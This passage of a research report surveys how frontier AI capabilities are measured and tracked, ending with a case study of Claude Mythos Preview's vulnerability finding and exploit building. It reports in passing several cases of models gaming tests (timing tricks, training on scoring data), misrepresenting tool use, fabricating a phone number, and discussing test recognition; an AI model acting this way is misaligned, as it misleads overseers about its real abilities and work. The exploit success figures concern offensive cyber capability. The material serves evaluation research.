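Mythos 5 was the first test of the two explanations, since Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier, according to Anthropic (2026). A model released two months after Mythos Preview should have scored about 2.3 points higher than Mythos Preview at the old pace, and about 5 points higher at 28.8 points a year, the lower of the two faster rates. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher. Anthropic took this as evidence against a compounding acceleration. However, the upper end of the interval for Mythos 5 is 6.5 points above Mythos Preview's score, so this one result could not rule out the faster rate.

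By September, Anthropic had recalculated the whole index, which put Mythos 5 at 159.5 and Mythos 5.1, released about twelve weeks later, at 162.0. The gain of 2.5 points is slightly below the 3.1 expected at the old pace and well below the 6.6 expected at the faster one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had moved the trend line up once, without making it steeper. That seems the better reading so far, but the scores are noisy and all of them come from Anthropic.

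Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could use its extra size. The results for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fitted that explanation. Opus 5 fitted it less well, because it was the first Opus model to score above the trend, at about the same level as the Mythos models. Opus 5 may have learned from the larger models, or Anthropic may have applied the same research advances to it.

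The slope ratio in the original test uses only models that set a new high, so these follow-ups, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, did not affect it and would have been easy to overlook. After one model jumps ahead, the ratio leaves out the ordinary models that follow, even though they are good evidence that the pace hasn't changed. Anthropic plotted these models separately, and other developers should do the same.

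### What can distort a trend line

The most serious problem is the shortage of hard benchmarks. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its data were too easy for Mythos Preview. With *a* at 0.1, models with abilities of 155 and 160 would score 92.4% and 95.3% on a benchmark of difficulty 130, a gap of only 3 points. On a benchmark of difficulty 160, they would score 38% and 50%. A few faulty questions could erase the gap on the easier benchmark, so the new model's position depends on the few hard ones.

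Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. In later updates to the index, the score for Mythos 5 fell by 1.8 points between June and September as the number of benchmarks behind it rose from 67 to 97. The drop equals about seven weeks of progress, or nearly a third of Mythos Preview's distance above the trend line. Testers should therefore compare models using scores from the same version of the index.

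A trend built from old reports can also include their mistakes. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the scores, so it reran the test on one type. In the published figures, Opus 4.7's speed-up was 16% larger than Opus 4.6's (34.8 times compared with 30.1). In the new runs, it was 65% larger (50.7 times compared with 30.8).

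Some statistical corrections make a jump harder to see. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes an index of AI prices that adjusts uncertain capability scores towards the average for models that came onto the market in the same month. A typical formula is:

adjusted score = average + (score − average) × τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

Here τ is how widely true capabilities vary around the average and *s* is the error in the model's score. If both are 3 points, a model that appears to be 6 points above its peers is adjusted to 3 points above them. This adjustment makes sense for a price index, where one unreliable score could distort the result. In safety testing it would hide the kind of model that testers are looking for, because new models tend to have few scores and large errors.

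METR's time horizons provide another trend. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons are easier to interpret than index scores, but the same shortage of hard tasks limits them. METR gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR arrived at three incompatible time horizons, so there is no single figure to compare with a trend.

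A time horizon estimated from an index is not independent evidence, because if the index overstates a model's capability, the time horizon will too. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician read the scores off Anthropic's chart and converted them into time horizons for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. METR would have to run its own tasks on the models to provide an independent estimate.

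### New capabilities on the trend line, and known ones above it

A model can be on trend and still have a new capability. In the earlier comparison of hacking exercises, the new model solved 14 firmware exercises that the reference model had failed. If nothing else changed, its score on those 300 exercises would rise from 62% to 67%. With *a* at 0.1, that increase equals about 2 index points on this benchmark alone. If the index gives equal weight to 67 benchmarks, the total rises by only about 0.03 points, far less than the error bars for Mythos 5, which extend about 4 points either way.

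METR judged its test results for Mythos 5 consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. Those solutions may reflect new capabilities. To find out, METR would have to retest earlier models, including Mythos Preview, which was not public.

Mythos 5.1 also had an uneven profile. Its index score suggested no further acceleration, but METR found that the model's result in a contest to train a small language model quickly was consistent with an above-trend gain in certain research skills. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for such tasks. The model remained below expert level on two tests that relied more on judgement and open-ended reasoning.

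A model's index score can also rise well above the trend without any new capability. Suppose a model scores 75% on every benchmark where its predecessor scored 60%, because it makes fewer careless mistakes on questions its predecessor already got right some of the time. With *a* at 0.1, its index score rises by 7 points, about six months' progress at the old pace. The new model can't do any kind of task that its predecessor couldn't, but it might still be considerably more dangerous, as the 32-step example shows.

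Similar totals don't guarantee similar abilities either. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had almost the same index score. Anthropic asked both to plan a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three attempts are too few to measure reliability, but they are reason enough not to treat the models as interchangeable.

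Scores below the trend need the same caution. On the test of speeding up language-model training, Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of 32.6 times, compared with 50.7 times for Opus 4.7. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.8 seems to have had the ability but used it less consistently. Telling it to keep going might have closed much of the gap.

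Testers can fit a separate trend for each risk, so that an average doesn't hide gains in one field. Epoch AI has done this with an index for hacking alone. When a model scores above such a trend, testers can retest earlier models on the exercises that produced the gain.

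## Search for abilities that no existing test covers

A fixed test can find only the abilities its author thought to include. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likewise points out that human-written tests cover only risks somebody has already imagined. In the earlier comparison of hacking exercises, testers found the 14 firmware solutions because someone had included firmware exercises in the set of 300. Without those 20 exercises, the new model would have looked slightly weaker than the reference, and testers would have had no reason to look further.

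Testers can look for what their tests miss in several ways, described here roughly in order of the resources they need, from least to most. So far these methods have mostly found new tendencies (things a model is inclined to do) rather than new capabilities. An older model may be able to do the same thing but never do it unprompted.

### Read the transcripts

Every automated test produces a transcript of what the model wrote and which commands it ran, so testers can start their search without running new tests. Anthropic checked all the transcripts from its tests of Mythos Preview's AI research skills for broken tools, faulty test environments, refusals and cheating. It found two score-gaming methods it had not previously seen in these tests.

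One method, mentioned earlier, was to move calculations outside the part of the program that the test timed. The model used the other method in a forecasting task, where it found the data that the test would use to score its forecasts and trained its forecasting program on that data.

Both tricks raise a score without improving the skill the test is meant to measure, though finding the weaknesses in the tests takes some skill. Anthropic reports only that previous models had not used these tricks in these tests. Those models may have been unable to find the weaknesses, or they may never have looked. Until someone asks an earlier model to look, it is safer to call both tricks new tendencies than new abilities.

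Reading transcripts can also show that an apparent gain isn't real. In one session that Anthropic describes, a user asked Mythos Preview to speed up a program. After optimising it, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds. Someone who saw only the best times would have credited the model with a further 1.4% improvement.

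But transcripts cover only the tasks that testers set, so a wider search needs new tasks.

### Have a model write the tests

Testers can have a language model invent the tasks. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the model that writes the tasks the scientist and the model that attempts them the subject. One model can play both parts. The method repeats four steps:

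1. Keep an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting, and show the scientist a random sample.
2. Have the scientist write a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions, several versions of the task and a way to score the answers. The scientist checks its draft for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. Compare the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discard it unless the scientist judges it "interestingly new".
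4. Have the subject attempt the tasks several times. Record consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, then add the tasks to the archive.

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models. The run with the first pair cost about 10 cents per task.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 |
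| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 |

In the first pairing, about 20% of proposals still passed the novelty filter after 5,000 rounds, so the search was not exhausted. GPT-4o solved a new version of a well-known logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed at three arithmetic operations in a row.

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks from the first pairing clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers largely matched the automated scores, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of answers accepted by the scorer that people also accepted with the share of answers accepted by people that the scorer also accepted. The score would be 0.86 if, for example, both accepted 86 answers, the scorer alone accepted 18 and people alone accepted 10. People would then reject about one in six of the successes that the scorer recorded. Lu and colleagues did find that the scorer was slightly too generous.

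One of their showcased successes illustrates the problem. The task was to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. GPT-4o called it a square pyramid 3 units high, then gave its total height as 5 units without mentioning the block that would have to sit underneath. The views are also hard to reconcile. If the front view shows a square 4 units high with a 3-unit triangle on top, the object is 7 units tall in that view but 5 in the side view.

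The method counts a capability as "discovered" if the tested model solves a task consistently, even if earlier models could have solved it too. In the one relevant comparison, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o's 1,330 tasks to Llama 3 8B, a weaker model. Llama did much worse than GPT-4o on tasks with several steps of reasoning and came closer in creative writing. They did not test whether GPT-4o could do something that no earlier model could.

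A tester could look for new capabilities by running the same archive on both the new model and the reference model. Too few attempts per task would produce many false leads. Suppose both models solve every task half the time. With two attempts each, the new model would succeed twice and the reference model fail twice by chance on one task in 16, or about 83 of 1,330 tasks. With five attempts each, there would probably be only one or two false leads.

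People and the automated scorer agreed less on tasks that people rated very difficult, which is a bigger problem because new capabilities seem most likely to appear there. The choice of scientist, the model that proposes the tasks, also limits the search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed more interdisciplinary tasks than GPT-4o did, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes, so Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a similar loop, which adapts tasks according to how difficult they were and sometimes switches to a completely different kind of task.

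### Replay real conversations

Invented tasks may have little to do with what customers ask for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses real requests instead. Deployment Simulation, as OpenAI calls it, works like this:

1. Collect recent conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, and remove identifying information.
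2. Delete the older model's reply and have the candidate model write a new one.
3. Search the new replies for undesired behaviour, including kinds that nobody has listed in advance, and count how often each kind occurs.
4. Use these rates as forecasts of how often the behaviour will occur after release.
5. After the release, measure the rates in real conversations and compare them with the forecasts.

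OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It registered forecasts in advance for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking and made retrospective forecasts for other models in the GPT-5 series.

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of roughly 10. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15, and the worst would be about 1 or 100. When a behaviour's rate changed substantially after release, the simulation predicted the change better than OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts did.

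The models also seemed unable to tell simulated conversations from real ones, which makes it harder for a model to behave well only when it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests.

OpenAI found one new kind of misbehaviour in the conversations it studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. OpenAI says the simulation would have revealed this before release, but it reached that conclusion in hindsight. The misbehaviour is a new tendency, since doing sums in a browser is not really a new ability.

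The method is likely to miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, testers would need about 600,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replies. If a service handled 100 million messages a day, its users would encounter that failure about ten times a day.

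New capabilities are even harder to find this way because people's requests depend on what the product can already do. If the old energy assistant couldn't accept sound, its logs won't contain any boiler recordings. OpenAI acknowledges that past conversations may be a poor guide after a major product change or a new tool. In its data, much of the forecasting error came from imperfect simulation rather than changes in what people asked. But the releases in that data were all from one series, and a model with a new kind of input could change people's requests much more.

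The simulation also produces only one reply per conversation, so it can miss abilities that take several exchanges to emerge. To test longer work, OpenAI took 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent and replayed them with GPT-5.5. Another language model imitated the results of each command so that GPT-5.5 couldn't affect live systems. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past results, the replayed sessions became almost impossible to distinguish from real ones.

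If logs contain requests that the older model failed to fulfil, testers could still use them to find new capabilities by checking whether the candidate model succeeds. OpenAI says the method could forecast any property of a deployed model, though these results cover only undesired behaviour.

Outside testers can try a version of this with public data. When OpenAI used 100,000 chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, its average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

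### Compare two models' answers

Deployment Simulation looks mainly at the new model's behaviour. Model diffing instead compares two models to find differences that nobody specified in advance. The simplest version uses only the models' answers, so it works even when testers can access a model only through a developer's servers.

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a claim, such as "model A uses more tables". The researchers then tested these claims on another 500 prompts.

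The comparison found that a model researchers had deliberately trained to give risky financial advice gave harmful advice more often than the original. This claim applied to only 17 of the fresh prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model on all 17. The comparison also found that the trained model's answers averaged 68 tokens, down from 496 for the original. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

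The method missed a trait that rarely showed in the answers. Researchers had trained a model to assume that its user was a woman, but the model never stated this assumption in reply to the WildChat prompts. The comparison picked up only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. It would also miss an ability that none of the 1,000 prompts called for, and the differences it did find were all in what models tend to do.

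### Compare the models' internal activity

Researchers can look inside the models to find differences that don't show in the answers. At each stage of processing a text, a language model represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Under this assumption, the activations at any stage are roughly the sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

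A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of these directions. Researchers call each entry a feature, and they work out what it represents by reading the text that activates it most strongly. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single strength but two directions, because the models may store the same concept differently:

activations of model A ≈ *f*₁**a**₁ + *f*₂**a**₂ + *f*₃**a**₃ + …

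activations of model B ≈ *f*₁**b**₁ + *f*₂**b**₂ + *f*₃**b**₃ + …

Here *f* is the strength of a feature in the current text, and **a** and **b** are that feature's directions in the two models. Training adjusts the dictionary to reproduce both models' activations as closely as possible using only a few features at a time.

If a feature is useful only for model A, its direction in model B should shrink towards nothing. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

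model A's share = length of **a** / (length of **a** + length of **b**)

A feature with lengths of 3 and 3 has a share of 0.5, so both models use it. One with lengths of 3 and 0.1 has a share of 0.97 and looks specific to model A.

However, an ordinary crosscoder favours shared features. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 5 units in each model that uses it, with a penalty of 2 units per model. A feature shared by both models then produces a net gain of 6, compared with 3 for a feature specific to one model. Because the dictionary has limited room, most of it goes to shared features. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary study by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and were often hard to interpret. They think each one had to cover several concepts to reduce the error enough to be included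 in the dictionary.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the crosscoder's dictionary of features into three parts: one for model A only, one for model B only and one shared by both. The crosscoder reproduces each model's activations from that model's own part and the shared part, so training can't turn a feature in A's part into a shared one.

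They used this design on two pairs of small open models and found several features that affected behaviour:

- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, had a feature for claims of American superiority. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party.
- OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had one feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and another for identifying itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had a Communist Party feature like Qwen's.

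Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features but not the copyright feature, so the copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for.

The researchers checked the features by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Weakening the Communist Party feature made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do, and strengthening it made Qwen write propaganda. Strengthening GPT-OSS's copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening the feature made the model try to reproduce copyrighted text, but it mostly made the text up. So the feature controlled the refusal, but the model largely lacked the ability to recite the text.

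Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the steering on 30 prompts for the main political features and found almost no effect in the other model. They also tried to transfer each of the main features to the other model using a separately trained translation between the two models' activations, but none transferred.

### Are the model-specific features real?

Steering shows that a feature influences what a model writes, but not that the other model lacks the concept, as Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge. Llama may have learned what Communist Party rhetoric sounds like and stored that knowledge differently. All the features they highlight concern what a model tends to say or refuse, so none is evidence of a new capability.

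Some features that appear specific to one model are products of the method. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a small Google model before and after its training as a chatbot. An ordinary crosscoder identified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chatbot, but most were not. In some cases, the crosscoder's sparsity penalty had shrunk the older model's direction for a concept to zero even though that model still used the concept a little. In others, the older model represented the concept through a combination of different features. For example, the chatbot might have one feature for refusing to explain bombs, while the older model combined a feature for refusals with one for bombs.

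Minder and colleagues largely removed the problem with another training rule, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Jiralerspong and Bricken also use that rule, so the criticism applies mainly to older crosscoders. But Jiralerspong and Bricken's three-part design can create its own false positives, because it gives every feature in model A's part no direction in model B. On artificial data with known answers, the design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too.

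Results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs on Llama and Qwen, the American one in four, and narrower political features in only two or three. Most features the method labels as exclusive do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. According to Anthropic, a single comparison can produce thousands of candidates. By March 2026, the researchers had not tried the method on frontier models.

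A crosscoder can't tell a concept that a model has newly learned from an existing concept that has become active in different situations. Minder and colleagues leave this problem unsolved. It is the most serious limitation for testers because they need to make almost the same distinction when they decide whether a capability is new.

It is also unclear whether looking inside the models is worth the extra effort. Kempf and colleagues found that their simple comparison performed about as well as one that uses a sparse autoencoder. But the sparse autoencoder method only feeds both models' answers to a third model and compares the features they activate, so the result doesn't show that a crosscoder, which looks inside the two models, is unnecessary. Still, the refusals that Jiralerspong and Bricken found are visible in the models' answers, so a simple comparison with suitable prompts might have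 found them too. It makes sense to compare answers first and use a crosscoder when testers suspect that a model is hiding something or can't think of prompts that would reveal it.

### Try a long task in the real world

Some abilities appear only when a model has to do a job from start to finish. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose testing models on a few long, realistic tasks and closely examining what happens. In their first trial, they had Claude Opus 4.6 create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

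| Dimension | Typical open-world evaluation | App Store trial |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Live services or users | Apple's real submission process |
| Complexity and duration | Many linked steps that would take a person days or weeks | From writing the app to approval ten days later |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | One |
| Human intervention | People may remove incidental obstacles | Five interventions |
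| Method of evaluation | Close reading of the logs | Close reading of the logs |

The model took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app, which Apple approved. Kapoor and colleagues attributed four of the five interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash. The other was avoidable, because the model had lost track of login details it already had.

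The logs also showed a tendency that was not visible from the result. When a form had a field for a phone number, the model made up a number instead of asking for one. Kapoor and colleagues had told the model that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this.

This method provides more direct evidence of a practical capability than the other methods here, but one success doesn't establish reliability. Kapoor and colleagues also didn't give an earlier model the same task, so the trial can't show whether the capability was new.

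The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. A tester could run an earlier model 40 times for $1,000 by stopping just before submission, but that would leave Apple's review untested. Other tasks cost much more. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude models write a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run.

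Reading the logs can take longer than running the task. Logs of long tasks can contain hundreds of millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens, so testers have to rely on automated searches, which can miss things. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the logs so that others can check them. They also recommend practice runs, live monitoring, a record of every intervention and cost, and a clear statement of which capability the task measures.

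### Turn a lead into a finding

None of these methods proves that a capability is new. Each produces leads that testers need to confirm with new data. Otherwise, if a search flagged 2,000 differences that were all due to chance, testers using a check with a 5% false-alarm rate would still accept about 100 of them.

Suppose a transcript shows that a new model found a file containing the answers to its test. Testers can follow up in three steps.

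To see whether the result can be reproduced, testers run the same task again, say 20 times, with the same settings. If the model finds the file in six runs, the behaviour is real and occurs about 30% of the time. If the model never finds it again, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, so the lead is weak but not ruled out.

Testers can build a small test of perhaps 30 new tasks that require the same ability, with different programs and hiding places. They can add some tasks with nothing to find, to check for false claims. They give the model each task once without mentioning hidden files, which measures its tendency to look for them, and once with a direct instruction to look, which measures its capability to find them.

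**Run the reference model on it.** Use the same tools, time limits and instructions for both models. The results might look like this:

| | No mention of hidden files | Told to look for them |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| New model | 11 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

In this example, finding the files is a known capability, since the reference model usually finds them when told to look. The new model has a new tendency to look without being told. That tendency may still call for a safeguard, but it doesn't make evidence about the older model's abilities out of date.

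If the reference model had found no files even when told to look, the testers would have a candidate for a new capability. They would then need to retest the reference model with more attempts and better tools before calling the capability new.

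## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview and software vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, largely because of the model's skill at attacking software. Instead, Anthropic gave selected companies and software maintainers access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Sceptics replied that older and cheaper models could do much the same. Enough test results are now public to check most of both sides' claims.

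### Three claims in one

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic also reported that it was the first model to complete a long simulated attack on a company network.

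Finding flaws, building exploits and completing a long attack are different abilities, and a model can improve at one without improving much at the others. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is the natural model to compare against on all three. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

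Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it had those reports in April, but outsiders can't tell from a fingerprint whether a flaw is real or how hard it was to find.

### Finding weaknesses

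The best-known challenge came from Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company whose AI system for finding vulnerabilities competes with Anthropic's model. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how he tested eight small or inexpensive models on one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, a 17-year-old error in the FreeBSD operating system. He gave each model only the function that contained the flaw, explained that it handled data from the network, and asked once whether the code was secure. The models had no tools. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

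A second showcased flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was much harder. Only one of the eight models fully explained it, although the prompt specified which calculation to consider, and another classified the code as secure.

Fort had already done much of the models' searching for them. He asked them about a single function that he knew to be faulty, while Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability in a whole program. Anthropic's scaffold also narrowed the search, which makes the difference somewhat smaller. Mythos Preview first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and each copy of the model then focused on one file. But it did that ranking itself, and it still had to find the right function within the file.

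Another objection is that a model that called every piece of code vulnerable would have passed Fort's first test. After a reader raised this, Fort ran six of the models three times each on the flawed FreeBSD function and on the repaired version. They flagged the flawed version every time, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18 runs. Three of the models flagged both versions in every run, so their verdicts did not distinguish flawed code from repaired code. With false alarms at the overall rate of 12 in 18, the earlier example of a program with 1,000 functions and one flaw would produce about 670 false alarms. The true number would probably be lower, since repaired code resembles flawed code more closely than most functions do.

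Fort accepted the result and argued that it supported his main point that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE's system checks and filters what its models report.

Later tests gave older models less help, with conflicting results. Vidoc Security paired Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with an open-source coding agent. Opus 4.6 reproduced the harder OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave the same two models the right files but no hints, and reported that neither found either flaw. Opus 4.6's three successes in three runs suggest a success rate of at least 37%, so its failure in Semgrep's test is more likely due to a difference between the setups than to bad luck, unless Semgrep made very few attempts.

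If Vidoc's result holds up, a realistic user could have found the harder flaw with Opus 4.6. Vidoc paid less than $30 per file, so scanning 1,000 files would cost less than $30,000. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on the thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings.

Fort's later reply, *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, compares the public credits for newly found vulnerabilities. AISLE and Anthropic each had three in FreeBSD. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE had five and Anthropic had one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Fort limits his claim to finding flaws and says AISLE does not match Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

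These counts come from a founder promoting his product, though anyone can check them against the maintainers' notices. They are a poor way to rank the two systems, because neither company has said how much it spent on each program or how thoroughly it searched. AISLE's earlier record is better evidence. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE had already used models from several developers to find 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, some of them more than 25 years old. Anthropic's own results support the same conclusion. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them as high-severity.

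### Mozilla, curl and the money

Mozilla later credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). That is about 12 times as many as Opus 4.6 had found. Since Mozilla had been fixing those earlier flaws, Opus 4.6 had presumably missed most of the 271, though perhaps only because its search stopped after two weeks.

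Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers but said the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. This is only modest evidence that the capability was known, because a flaw can belong to a familiar class and still be too well hidden for any earlier model to find.

The result for curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, was much less impressive. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. According to Fort, the maintainers judged that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts four false alarms, apparently including the bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

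Mythos Preview missed flaws that others could find, because curl's maintainers had confirmed 12 more vulnerabilities by the time Fort wrote his reply. So the fact that earlier AI tools had been used on curl can't fully explain why it found only one. But five reports are too few to estimate its accuracy. With one real vulnerability in five, the share of its reports that describe real vulnerabilities could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

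Across 21 large organisations, public disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, or about 3.6 times that level. Epoch AI warns against crediting the model with the whole rise, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits. The organisations could have reached the May total with an unchanged model by spending about 3.6 times as much on the search, provided they still found as many flaws per dollar.

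There is strong evidence that finding vulnerabilities was a known capability. Mythos Preview is probably better at it than earlier models, but how much better is uncertain. Epoch AI thinks the improvement is mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, both of which save human reviewers time.

Testers could measure the improvement by giving Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview identical old versions of several programs, with the same scaffold and budget. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote each report would count the real flaws and the false alarms. The test should cover many flaws, because a comparison on only one would prove little. If a model finds the OpenBSD flaw in one run out of 1,000 on average, an equally good model has a 37% chance of missing it in all of its 1,000 runs.

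### Building working exploits

The evidence of a jump is much stronger for exploits. The table compares Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on four tests, the first two from Carlini and colleagues and the last two from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws | A working exploit | 2 | 181 |
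| About 7,000 entry points in open-source software | Full control of the program | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in a browser component | Running any code the attacker chooses | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws in widely used software | Running code without permission | 15 | 157 |

Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to exploit the Firefox flaws. If it made 400, its success rate was one in 200, and an attacker who made 600 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. On ExploitGym, its success rate was just under 2%, compared with 17% for Mythos Preview. By the definition used here, both tests show a known capability that became far more reliable.

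Both tests also made the task easier than a real attack. The Firefox test left out layers of defence, including the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain an attack. ExploitGym ran with security protections turned off.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench, which left the protections on. Every model used the same scaffold and had six attempts at each flaw. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview went on to run code of its choice, and it did so on 21 of the 41 flaws.

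This is the best candidate for a new capability in the dispute, though six attempts per flaw are too few to rule out occasional success on any one of them. An earlier model that failed all 246 attempts across the 41 flaws probably had an average success rate below about 1.2%. Another model on the public scoreboard exploited two of the 41 with a private scaffold, which suggests that the shared scaffold limited at least one model's performance.

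Leaked answers are another concern, because the flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym are old ones that developers have already fixed. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions when they asked it to exploit known flaws. A third test avoids most of this problem by using 12 flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), all of which attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12. Among the other models, only Opus 4.7 exploited any of the harder contracts, and it exploited just one. With only eight attempts each, though, some of the other models may have been unlucky.

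Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts, so a simple reporting error on that benchmark is unlikely.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. The index also isn't independent of the other evidence, since much of the jump comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the smart-contract test and the simulated attacks described below.

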